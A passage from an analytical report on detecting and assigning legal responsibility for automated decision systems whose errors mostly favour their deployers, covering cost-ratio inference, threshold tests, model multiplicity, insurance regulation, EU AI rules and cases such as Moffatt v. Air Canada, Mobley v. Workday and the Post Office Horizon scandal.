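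If 80 patients in 100 need longer than the forecast and 20 need less, then *b*/*a* = 80/20 = 4. The forecaster is acting as if forecasting a day too many were four times as bad as forecasting a day too few. One would expect roughly these priorities from an insurer that pays for the extra days while patients suffer the consequences of leaving early.

The same shortcut doesn't work for yes-or-no decisions. The imaginary agency in the first section used a threshold of 0.2, which meant counting a missed fraud as four times as bad as a false accusation. But it made 155 false accusations and missed 10 frauds, a ratio of more than fifteen to one. The four-to-one weighting is visible only in the cases close to the threshold.

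This reasoning assumes that the forecaster is rational. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) shows that standard tests can hardly distinguish an irrational forecaster from a rational one who minds one kind of error more than the other. The 80–20 pattern could also come from software trained on old stays that insurers had cut short, even if its makers minded both errors equally.

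A partial check is whether a single cost ratio fits different kinds of case. If 80% of stroke patients and 80% of hip-fracture patients need longer than forecast, a ratio of four explains both. If the figures are 95% and 50%, no single ratio explains both, and the software has probably ignored something useful about the diagnosis. Patton and Timmermann develop a general test of this kind, and point out that an investigator who assumes less about the costs has to assume more about the data. Some comparisons are uninformative or invalid, and Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments*, offer a statistical method for choosing among them.

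Passing this check doesn't prove that anyone chose to weigh the errors unequally, since faulty records could shorten every forecast in the same way. Cost inference is more useful for testing a deployer's claims. If an insurer claims to weigh both errors equally but its forecasts imply that one counts four times as much as the other, it should explain the discrepancy.

### Why average success rates mislead

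A deployer may reply that most of its refusals or fraud flags are right. Suppose an agency flags 80 claims that are each 95% likely to be fraudulent and 20 that are each 25% likely. About 81 of the 100 flags will be correct, even though 20 of the people flagged each have a 75% chance of being innocent.

Researchers have studied this problem in police searches, to learn whether officers search some racial groups on weaker evidence. The outcome test compares hit rates, the share of searches that find drugs, weapons or other contraband. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) explains that a lower hit rate for minority drivers suggests that officers search them on less evidence.

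Hit rates can differ between groups even when officers apply the same standard to everyone. Suppose officers search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. If the drivers who meet that threshold all have a 60% chance in group A and a 30% chance in group B, the hit rates will be 60% and 30%.

The outcome test can also miss discrimination. Suppose officers search drivers in group A only when the chance of a hit is at least 50%, and every driver they search is exactly at 50%. They search drivers in group B when the chance is at least 10%, and half the drivers they search are at 10% and half at 90%. Both hit rates are 50%, but officers will search people in group B on far weaker evidence. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality, and it arises because the hit rate averages over every search, although only the searches officers nearly didn't make reveal the standard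 they use.

The threshold test is meant to estimate the standard itself. It assumes that officers judge the chance of a hit from what they see and search when that chance passes a threshold, which may differ by race. Fitting a statistical model to the recorded searches and hits then gives estimates of the thresholds and of the spread of suspicion within each group. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) describes the test as a hybrid of outcome analysis and benchmark analysis, which compares how often police search each group.

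The choice of test mattered in Raleigh, North Carolina. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) reports that the outcome test pointed to discrimination against white drivers, while the benchmark and threshold tests pointed to discrimination against black drivers. All three tests pointed to discrimination against Hispanic drivers. The researchers therefore suspect that the outcome test was misleading about black drivers, though they admit it is hard to be sure. The threshold test's weakness is that it relies on a simplified model of officers' decisions that nobody can check directly.

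An auditor of an AI system can often avoid that weakness, because the software records its scores. She can have experts review the claims that barely crossed the cut-off. If three-quarters of the people who made those claims turn out to be innocent, the agency's working threshold is about a 25% chance of guilt, whatever its overall success rate. She would need something like the threshold test only where human reviewers decide without recording how sure they are.

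The same idea can test for self-interest. Cigna pays claims with employers' money in some health plans and with its own in others. An auditor could compare the weakest claims that such an insurer pays in each kind of plan. Suppose it pays claims that are at least 50% likely to be valid when the money is an employer's, but requires 80% when the money is its own. Saving its own money would be an obvious explanation, but before accepting it, the auditor would have to rule out others, such as employers asking for generous treatment of their staff.

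### Comparing contracts and dates

Sometimes a vendor uses one tool for several clients and earns more from refusals under some contracts than others. EviCore, for example, keeps or shares the savings under its "risk contracts". The auditor can run the same 1,000 stored requests through the tool under each client's settings. Since the requests are identical, any difference in the results beyond the software's normal variation must come from the settings. Some differences will be legitimate because plans cover different things, so the vendor should get a chance to explain them. This comparison doesn't test the human reviewers, who may be influenced by a contract even if the software's results aren't.

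The auditor can include the reviewers by comparing decisions before and after a financial change. Suppose one insurer switches to a savings-sharing contract in January, while another keeps paying the same vendor a flat fee. Experts estimate the share of valid requests that the vendor refused for each insurer before and after January.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer that switched | 2% | 5% | +3 points |
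| Insurer that kept the flat fee | 2% | 3% | +1 point |
| Difference | | | +2 points |

Wrongful refusals also rose a little at the insurer that didn't switch, perhaps because of a new medical guideline. Subtracting that rise leaves two points, which is the estimated effect of the contract if both insurers would otherwise have seen the same rise.

That assumption often fails. An insurer may switch because its costs are already climbing, or replace its staff and its contract in the same month. Doctors may also respond by sending fewer requests, which changes the mix of cases. Looking only at the weeks around the change, as in Hausman's study of ICE's tool, makes coincidences less likely but can miss effects that build up slowly.

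A total refusal rate can't replace the expert review. If the second insurer's patients began requesting more unnecessary scans, its refusal rate would rise even if it made no more mistakes. A clear effect also doesn't prove that anyone ordered it, because reviewers may adjust to a contract without being told to.

### Whether a more balanced model was available

Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individual people, which researchers call model multiplicity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes that one model might select far more people from one group than from another, while an equally accurate model selects from both at similar rates. This gives some reason to doubt a deployer's claim that accuracy required its pattern of errors.

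*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that finding the *least* discriminatory model of a given accuracy is hard, but that a firm can almost always find a *less* discriminatory one than it already has. This applies only where the firm's model falls short of the best achievable accuracy. The paper's argument concerns gaps between groups, but a similar one works for the direction of errors, because a firm can often change that direction just by moving the decision threshold.

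Suppose an insurer refuses claims that a calibrated system scores as less than 50% likely to be valid. About half of the claims just below that cut-off are valid, so paying 100 of them would mean about 50 fewer wrongful refusals and 50 more wrongful payments, and accuracy would hardly change. If the cut-off is 80%, paying 100 claims just below it would mean about 80 fewer wrongful refusals and only 20 more wrongful payments. That would make the system more accurate, so the insurer can't justify the 80% cut-off on grounds of accuracy.

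Because an alternative is so often available, its existence is weak evidence of what the deployer intended. It is much stronger evidence if the deployer tested that alternative and rejected it.

Chance can also distort the comparison. Developers measure multiplicity on the labelled data they have, according to *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025). If they try 500 models on the same 1,000 claims and pick the one with the most balanced errors, some of that balance will be due to chance, so they need to check it on new claims. An outsider usually can't run the search without the training data, which is the kind of material UnitedHealth may withhold in the Lokken case.

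*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* also describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions, so an auditor could not have told them apart by comparing only their errors. Gender influenced one model, while the other relied on factors such as income and tax history.

In US discrimination law, a plaintiff can answer a firm's justification by pointing to an alternative that serves the firm's goals equally well with less disparity between groups. By 2024, several federal and state regulators had told firms to look for such alternatives. This approach helps a group that suffers more than others, but it doesn't help claimants if an insurer wrongly refuses them at the same rate regardless of race or sex.

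### Asking a language model the opposite question

With a language model, the wording of the question can create the tilt, as the words "at all" did in the humanities grants case. An auditor can test for this by running the same cases with the question reversed, then with a neutral question.

Suppose an insurer gives a model 500 claim files and asks of each, "Is there any reason to refuse this claim?" The model answers yes for 200. An auditor then asks of the same files, "Is there any reason to pay this claim?" and gets 420 yeses. That makes 620 yeses for 500 files, so the model must have answered yes to both questions for at least 120 files. For those files, whether the model's answer supported refusal or payment depended on which question the insurer chose to ask.

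A neutral version would ask whether the policy covers the claim, supply the policy, and allow "covered", "not covered" or "unclear". If the model then marks only 90 claims as not covered, the original question produced 110 more grounds for refusal than the neutral one. Experts still have to decide which of those grounds were sound. A model trained on years of wrongful refusals might recommend refusal under every wording, and this test would miss that.

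The test assumes that only the question changed, so the auditor needs the version of the model that the insurer used and any standing instructions the insurer added. She should also run each question several times. If repeating the original question changes the answer for 5% of files, a 5% change after rewording is not evidence that the new wording had an effect.

Some models may lean towards answering "yes", which benefits an insurer if "yes" always means "refuse", even though the model isn't biased towards the insurer. Reversing the question so that "yes" means "pay" would reveal the problem, and a developer could then fix it by asking the model to choose between named outcomes. An insurer that kept its original wording after seeing these results would find it harder to call the errors accidental.

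### Records that bear on purpose

An insurer that trained its model on bad records can have exactly the same error profile as one that ordered more refusals, so you can't distinguish them by counting errors. Evidence of purpose comes from what people knew and chose, and some of the most useful records are routine ones.

| Record | What would point to purpose | What could explain it innocently |
|---|---|---|
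| Threshold changes | Managers raised refusals after a disappointing savings report, without new evidence about errors | The scores had become miscalibrated |
| Rejected model versions | Managers turned down an equally accurate version with fewer wrongful refusals because it saved less | The version was unreliable on new cases |
| Staff rewards | Bonuses rose with savings, and wrongful refusals cost nobody anything | Separate quality checks also affected pay |
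| Corrected errors | Staff quickly fixed faults that cost the company money and left known faults that hurt claimants | The remaining faults were harder to fix |

A version history like the one ICE had to release lets an investigator match each change to the reason staff gave at the time. The direction of the changes is also informative, but it must be interpreted as carefully as the count of errors. If an insurer moved its cut-off eight times and each move was equally likely to go either way, the chance of all eight increasing refusals would be 1 in 256. But if fraud was rising throughout, eight honest adjustments could all have increased refusals.

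Rejected versions of the system can be the strongest evidence, because they show that the deployer chose between known results. A comparison of versions that lists wrongful refusals next to savings would show that managers saw both. If it lists only savings, they may never have known about the refusals.

Staff rewards need no written instruction to refuse valid claims. Like naviHealth's 1% target, though, they prove an incentive more clearly than an intention.

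The record of corrected errors is most useful for showing that a deployer kept a fault. Suppose an insurer's staff log 40 faults that cost the company money and 40 of similar difficulty that cost claimants money. Within a month, they fix 36 of the first group and 8 of the second. Inattention is a poor explanation for the difference, since staff had logged all 80. But the log wouldn't show that anyone introduced the faults deliberately.

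### What regulators can demand in 2026

Each US state regulates its own insurers, and the states coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). NAIC has been drafting a questionnaire on AI, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, which twelve states, including California and Florida, began testing in March 2026. The August papers of NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) contain the fifth draft. The group planned to consider a later draft for adoption in November.

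States use the questionnaire under their existing powers to examine insurers. It isn't a certification scheme or a new law, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) points out. Taking part in the pilot could be compulsory in some states, according to the law firm Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026).

The draft's four parts cover how many AI systems an insurer uses and for what, how it oversees them, details of its high-risk models, and the data behind them. For a high-risk model, examiners can ask how the insurer tested it for accuracy and unfair discrimination, when it last did so, and whether it can modify the model. They can also ask how staff find and resolve errors.

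**None of the questions covers whom the errors favor.** An insurer could report that its model is 95% accurate without saying whether the other 5% are mostly wrongful refusals. States can add their own questions, so an examiner could ask for separate counts of wrongful refusals and wrongful payments, the method used to count them, and every threshold change with the reason for it.

Two of the draft's definitions could leave gaps. The draft defines an "AI model" as something that learns from data, so the detailed questions might not cover a fixed list like Cigna's PxDx. It also lets insurers set their own criteria for which models are high-risk, although examiners can ask for the risk assessment and a full list of models.

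At the group's August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, suggested looking for evidence that monitoring leads to action, such as whether the insurer adjusted a threshold, restricted the model or added human review when a model performed badly. That is a sensible test of whether anyone is paying attention. To detect self-interest, an examiner would also have to ask whether the insurer acts as quickly when the errors save it money. Imsirovic also warned that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment, and EviCore's adjustable cut-off illustrates the difference.

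Insurers' answers will stay confidential under state examination laws, so regulators may learn much that patients and researchers never see, as happened with Allstate.

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators a more explicit right of access. Under *Article 74*, national authorities get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data its provider (the organization that develops the system or has it developed) used to train, validate and test it. They can obtain source code only if they need it to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests using the data and documents have proved insufficient. That limit matters little for most audits of one-sided error, because scores, thresholds and outcomes are more useful than code.

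The larger gap is that training and test data predate a system's use, while one-sided error appears in the deployer's live decisions. The Act extends the authorities' general investigative powers to deployers, but these are for checking compliance with the Act, which doesn't set an acceptable balance of errors. The financial supervisor normally does this checking for banks and other regulated financial institutions.

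Most of this access will have little effect in 2026. Since 2 August, the authorities have been able to enforce the rules already in force, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the Act's high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. As adopted in 2024, that list includes decisions on public benefits and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not private insurers' handling of claims. The rules would therefore cover an agency that used a learned model in place of Robodebt's averaging, but might not cover a private insurer's software for refusing claims.

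The European Commission's *Article 77*, as amended, lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, get documents from the national authority if they need them for their work. If the documents aren't enough, these bodies can ask the authority to organize technical tests of the system.

Outside auditors have no comparable general right. An auditor the deployer hires gets the access the contract allows, and the deployer may not control all of that access. Imsirovic noted that insurers can struggle to get testing rights from their vendors. Plaintiffs need a court order, and researchers studying a public agency may have to sue for records, as Evans and Koulish did.

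An auditor with limited access should at least insist on drawing the sample herself from a complete list of decisions. If the insurer picks the 200 files, the count shows only how those files turned out. The system she audits may also differ from the one the insurer uses on its customers.

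## Whether "the algorithm decided" protects the deployer in law

Even if an audit shows that an insurer's mistakes mostly favour it, someone still has to hold the insurer responsible. The insurer may answer that the machine made the decision, that a doctor made it and the machine only advised, that nobody intended any harm, or that the patient can't prove her case. Courts have been unsympathetic to the argument that the machine decided. Deployers get much more protection from problems of proof and from federal laws that limit what patients can sue for.

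### Blaming the machine

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused to refund the difference because its policy required him to apply before flying. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and awarded him C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

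Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal summarized this argument as a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", a phrase now widely but wrongly attributed to the airline. The tribunal replied that a chatbot is just part of the company's website.

Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision a milestone. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, is more cautious, because the decision is low-level and its analysis of the problem is superficial. A better-argued defence would probably still have failed. Companies are usually responsible for what their employees and agents tell customers, so arguing that the chatbot was an agent rather than software would not have helped.

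The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to civil lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The deployer can still defend itself on other grounds. Suppose a clinic's AI system wrongly puts a patient at the back of the queue and her condition worsens. The clinic can argue that she would have got worse anyway, that no careful clinic could have foreseen the fault, or that the company that sold the software was partly to blame.

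Blaming the seller can save a deployer a lot of money. In California, defendants who share the fault for an injury each pay for pain and suffering only in proportion to their own share. If a jury awards $200,000 for pain and suffering and puts 70% of the fault on the seller and 30% on the deployer, the deployer owes $60,000. The state's Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants who cause harm intentionally can't reduce their payments this way, so proof that a deployer deliberately caused the error could be expensive for it.

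### The industry's objections to AB 316

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) records the main objections to the bill. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said the bill restricted what defendants could argue before anyone had settled when people should be able to sue over AI at all. The group predicted a flood of lawsuits that would discourage investment. TechNet, another industry group, said the bill risked imposing strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

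The committee replied that the bill didn't change the grounds for liability, and that opponents had not explained why a company should escape liability by blaming its tool. The committee was right that the bill didn't impose strict liability, because a plaintiff who would otherwise have to prove negligence still has to prove it under the law.

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce made a better objection, reported in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). They feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even if it bore on causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault. The final law has a clause protecting those kinds of evidence, which the version before the committee lacked. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in its letter *Request for Signature* (2025) that the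 Senate's amendments removed the opposition and that the Legislature passed the bill unanimously.

That compromise narrowed the law. The Assembly committee had described the bill as a way to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system acted unforeseeably, but the final text lets them present evidence that it did. That argument might still succeed for a company whose new system fails in a bizarre way on its first day, but it would be much harder to make for a company that has reversed thousands of similar refusals on appeal.

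AB 316 probably changes few results, since the Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI. The sponsors' best argument is that a clear rule saves injured people from years of litigation over the question. The law covers only systems that "infer" how to produce their outputs, which may exclude fixed rules like Robodebt's averaging. But claiming that such a system acted autonomously would be even less plausible, because officials wrote the rules it followed.

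### Suing the company that made the tool

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the seller of a tool can be liable as well as the organization that uses it. Workday sells software that helps employers screen job applicants. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none, and he alleges that it discriminates by race, age and disability.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers using its software. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes her warning that separating software from human decision-makers could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". The law firm Seyfarth describes her example, in which a seller deliberately builds a tool that rejects graduates of historically black colleges, and employers use it without knowing this.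 If only employers could be liable for intentional discrimination, nobody would be liable in this example, because the employers didn't intend to discriminate.

Workday then argued that it doesn't recommend or screen out applicants. Lin rejected this in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). One Workday tool compares an applicant's skills with the job and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin wrote that even if the software can't reject anyone by itself, Mobley claims it takes part in the decision, and an applicant rated "low" could count as someone Workday had declined to recommend. Her order lets Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they can join the case.

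The case moved forward on most points in 2026. On 22 June, Lin let claims under California's employment law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that this law makes Workday liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin threw out a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff because the plaintiffs had added them without permission. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal early, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

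None of these rulings finds that the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does and told HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. The rulings also don't excuse employers. Like Judge McMahon's decision on ChatGPT and the humanities grants, they treat a tool's output as the responsibility of the organizations behind it.

### A human signed the refusal

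A deployer can avoid the question of machine responsibility by having a person approve every decision, which the law often requires in health insurance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization determinations* requires a Medicare Advantage insurer to have a doctor or another suitable health professional review any refusal on medical grounds before issuing it. Medicare's regulator has also said that insurers are responsible for making sure their algorithms follow the rules, according to the Heart Rhythm Society's *CMS Releases FAQs on Medicare Advantage Plan Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

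Seven states passed their own laws in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen states, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). All the laws put a human in charge of refusals, but they differ in what they require of that person. The details below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), the American Medical Association's *State legislative update*, the Arizona Legislature's *HB 2175* (2025), the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) and the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026).

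| State | Rule for refusals on medical grounds | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California | The tool may not deny, delay or modify care. A clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and her individual circumstances | January 2025 |
| Texas | An automated system may not make a refusal "wholly or partly" | September 2025 |
| Washington | AI may not be the only basis. The reviewer must consider the same three things as in California | June 2026 |
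| Iowa | AI may not be the only basis. A qualified reviewer must make the refusal | July 2026 |
| Arizona | A medical director must review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgement | July 2026 |
| Colorado | A refusal may not rest only on AI output. A qualified professional must review and approve it | January 2027 |

Suppose an insurer's software recommends 1,000 refusals and a doctor signs each after three seconds without opening a file. In Iowa, the insurer could argue that the AI was not the only basis for the refusals, because a qualified person agreed with it. That argument shouldn't work in California, where the law requires the doctor to review and consider the patient's history, which nobody can do in three seconds.

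Texas's ban on even partly automated refusals sounds stricter still, but may be hard to apply. EviCore's algorithm only selects which requests its staff examine, so a court would have to decide whether that makes the refusals that follow partly automated. California's ban on tools that "delay" care raises a similar problem, since a request that goes to a human takes longer than one the software approves. Read literally, the ban could prevent insurers from using software to sort requests at all, which legislators probably didn't intend.

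The lawsuit over Cigna's PxDx could test how much review is enough. Cigna argued that its plans gave it discretion to use the system, but the judge pointed to the plans' promise that a "medical director" would decide, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Refuses to Dismiss Challenge*. Whether 1.2 seconds can count as a doctor's review remains undecided because, as Courthouse News points out, a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss asks only whether the claim is plausible.

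Regulators will need better data to enforce these laws. Washington will make insurers report the percentage of their refusals that were AI-assisted, but that won't show how often reviewers disagreed with the software. If 600 refusals were AI-assisted, the software might have recommended 601 or 1,200, and only the second figure would suggest that reviewers often overruled it. Insurers should have to report both how many refusals the software recommended and how many of those the reviewers approved.

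A regulator could also test reviewers directly by slipping claims that independent doctors have judged valid into the pile marked for refusal. A reviewer who catches half of these wrongful refusals would miss ten in a row less than once in 1,000 tries. If she signs all ten, she probably isn't reading the files or can't tell from them which claims are valid.

### Scores that decide in practice

The European Union's top court has addressed the argument that a tool only advises. The EU's data protection law (GDPR) generally bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect someone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA said it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions.

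In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise applicants might get no explanation of the score, because the lender that made the decision couldn't explain it and the agency, which could, had no duty to do so.

Under this approach, what matters is how the human uses the score, not only whether a human was involved. There is no set threshold for how strong the score's influence must be. A lender that refuses 99% of applicants with low scores clearly relies on the scores, but one that refuses 60% may have other good reasons for its refusals. National courts have to decide such cases on the evidence, so they again need to know how often people depart from the score.

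### What counts as intent

The Assembly committee that examined AB 316 asked how claims that require intent, such as fraud, would work if an AI system caused the harm. This question is often easier than it sounds when the error is one-sided, because a court can ask what the people who chose or kept the system knew. How much they had to know depends on the claim.

| Claim | State of mind required | Could an unchecked error be enough? |
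|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | None | Yes, if it breaks a promise |
| Negligence | None, but the deployer must have failed to take reasonable care | Often |
| Bad faith by an insurer, in California | None, but the insurer must have acted unreasonably | Yes, if it didn't investigate properly |
| Fraud | Knowing a statement was false, or not caring whether it was true | Only if the deployer was reckless |
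| False claims for US government money | Actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | Only if the ignorance was deliberate or reckless |
| Intentional discrimination, in US law | Acting because of race, sex or a similar characteristic | No |
| Disparate impact, in US law | None | Yes, if a protected group suffers more and the deployer can't justify it |

In California, an insurer can act in bad faith without malice, by being careless with a claim. In *Egan v. Mutual of Omaha* (1979), an insurer cut off a roofer's disability payments without consulting his doctors or having an independent doctor examine him. The state's Supreme Court held that an insurer can't reasonably refuse a claim without investigating it thoroughly. A refusal based only on an algorithm's score would be hard to defend under that rule. Punitive damages require more, including proof that someone senior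 took part in the wrongdoing or approved it.

Intentional discrimination is much harder to prove. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for government jobs, although nearly all of them were men. The US Supreme Court found no intentional discrimination, because the state had chosen the policy despite its effect on women, not in order to produce that effect. By that standard, a company that knows its tool hurts one group more, and keeps it only to save money, may not have discriminated intentionally.

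Disparate impact claims fill part of that gap because they can succeed on effects alone. The Supreme Court accepted them in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where an employer required diplomas and test scores that excluded many Black workers and had no proven connection to the job. Mobley's age claim uses the same theory. In March 2026, Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants bring such claims, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have said it doesn't, HR Dive reports.

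In April 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department and the federal employment regulator to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order doesn't prevent private lawsuits like Mobley's. Some states are moving the same way. The law firm Baker Botts contrasts AB 316 with a Texas law that took effect the same day and focuses on intentional misconduct.

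### Choosing not to know

A deployer that never measures its errors can truthfully say it didn't know about them. US law has an answer to this for people who avoid the truth on purpose. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it had copied anything. The Supreme Court treated the company as if it had known about the patent. It set two conditions for this kind of wilful blindness:

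1. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

Suppose an insurer's analysts warn that a sample of refused claims would probably show hundreds of mistakes, and a manager cancels the sample so there will be no record. The insurer then meets both conditions. It meets neither if nobody thought of taking a sample. If the manager cancels the sample to save $50,000, the case depends on whether anyone believes that reason.

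Violations of the False Claims Act, which punishes false claims for government money, are easier to prove because reckless disregard is enough. The civil claims that Practice Fusion settled came under this law. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that knowledge under the Act depends on what a company believed at the time, so a company that thought it was breaking the rules can't escape liability because its lawyers later find a reasonable reading under which it wasn't.

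These rules still give insurers a reason not to check their refusals, because a check may create evidence that the insurer knowingly kept a fault, whereas an insurer that never checks may be merely negligent. Legislators can reduce this problem by making the check compulsory, so that an insurer that skips it breaks the law, whatever it knew about the errors. California requires insurers to review their tools' performance and outcomes periodically, and Colorado will require them to keep audit logs. But California's law requires insurers to maximize accuracy, and an accurate tool can still make most of its mistakes in the insurer's favour.

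### When the deployer holds the evidence

Most patients don't know whether software played any part in a refusal. Three of the patients who sued Cigna lost part of their case for this reason. A Cigna medical officer said in a sworn statement that Cigna sends a special letter with every PxDx refusal, and that none of the three had received one. The patients believed Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence, so the judge accepted her account (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

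Delay is another obstacle to suing. Cigna refused Randall Rentsch's claim in February 2018. He says he found out about PxDx from ProPublica's 2023 reporting, although his refusal letter seems to have mentioned PxDx. Cigna argued that he had missed his plan's three-year deadline for filing a lawsuit.

Patients may also have to finish the insurer's own appeals before they can go to court. Cigna argued in *Defendant Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that two of the patients suing it had not. The patients argued in *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Cigna had broken the rules for handling claims and that appealing would have been futile. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits on another ground, that the patients had not identified the plan terms entitling them to payment. An appeals requirement can be reasonable because it lets an insurer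 fix mistakes cheaply. But when hardly anyone appeals, it can also prevent most wrongly refused patients from suing.

Trade secrecy can also protect the deployer. In the Lokken case, UnitedHealth may withhold the data and source code behind nH Predict. Houston teachers had more success challenging the secret software their school district used to rate them. In 2017 a federal judge let them argue that firing people over scores they couldn't check denied them due process. The district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over such scores while they remained unverifiable. That argument applies mainly to public bodies, because private companies don't generally owe people due process under the US Constitution.

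People in the EU have a stronger right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear account of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to a regulator or court, which decides what the customer may see.

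This right helps people correct mistakes about themselves, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. It helps much less with one-sided error. The explanation "We scored you low because you moved house twice" may be true, but finding out whether most people who moved twice would have paid their bills requires other people's records.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does more to help injured people prove a case. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Anyone who shows her claim is plausible can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

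A court must also presume that there was a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is at least likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove the opposite. This moves the burden of proof towards the manufacturer, which has the records.

The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It leaves out most of the harms in this subject, including purely financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy, so someone wrongly refused a loan can't claim under it. A patient who became sicker because faulty software delayed her treatment might have a claim, but normally against the software's manufacturer. An insurer that uses the software isn't liable under the directive unless it built or substantially modified the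 software.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims against organizations that use AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Victims of financial errors therefore depend mainly on data protection law and each country's ordinary rules about fault.

### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

English criminal courts have put the burden of proof on the person who says a computer was wrong, with terrible results. The Post Office used Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office told the sub-postmaster who ran the branch to make up the difference. Software faults created some of these shortfalls, so the Post Office could collect money that nobody owed. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, and the Post Office itself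 brought most of the prosecutions.

English law used to require prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought the rule impractical as computers became common. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Sub-postmasters could not find that evidence because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults.

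The presumption also concerns how often a computer works properly in general, but a court needs to know how often it is right when it reports missing money. Suppose that in one year, across 10,000 branches, the software creates a false shortfall in 50 and staff steal from 25 others. The computer works properly in 99.5% of branches, yet two-thirds of the branches with a shortfall have done nothing wrong.

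In 2019 a judge in a civil case found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The sub-postmasters' lawyers had obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors after the Post Office resisted disclosing it. In 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions and condemned the Post Office for failing to investigate the faults or disclose them. The presumption wasn't the only cause of the convictions, because prosecutors already had a duty to disclose evidence that could help the defence. If the Post Office had followed that duty, defendants could have rebutted the presumption.

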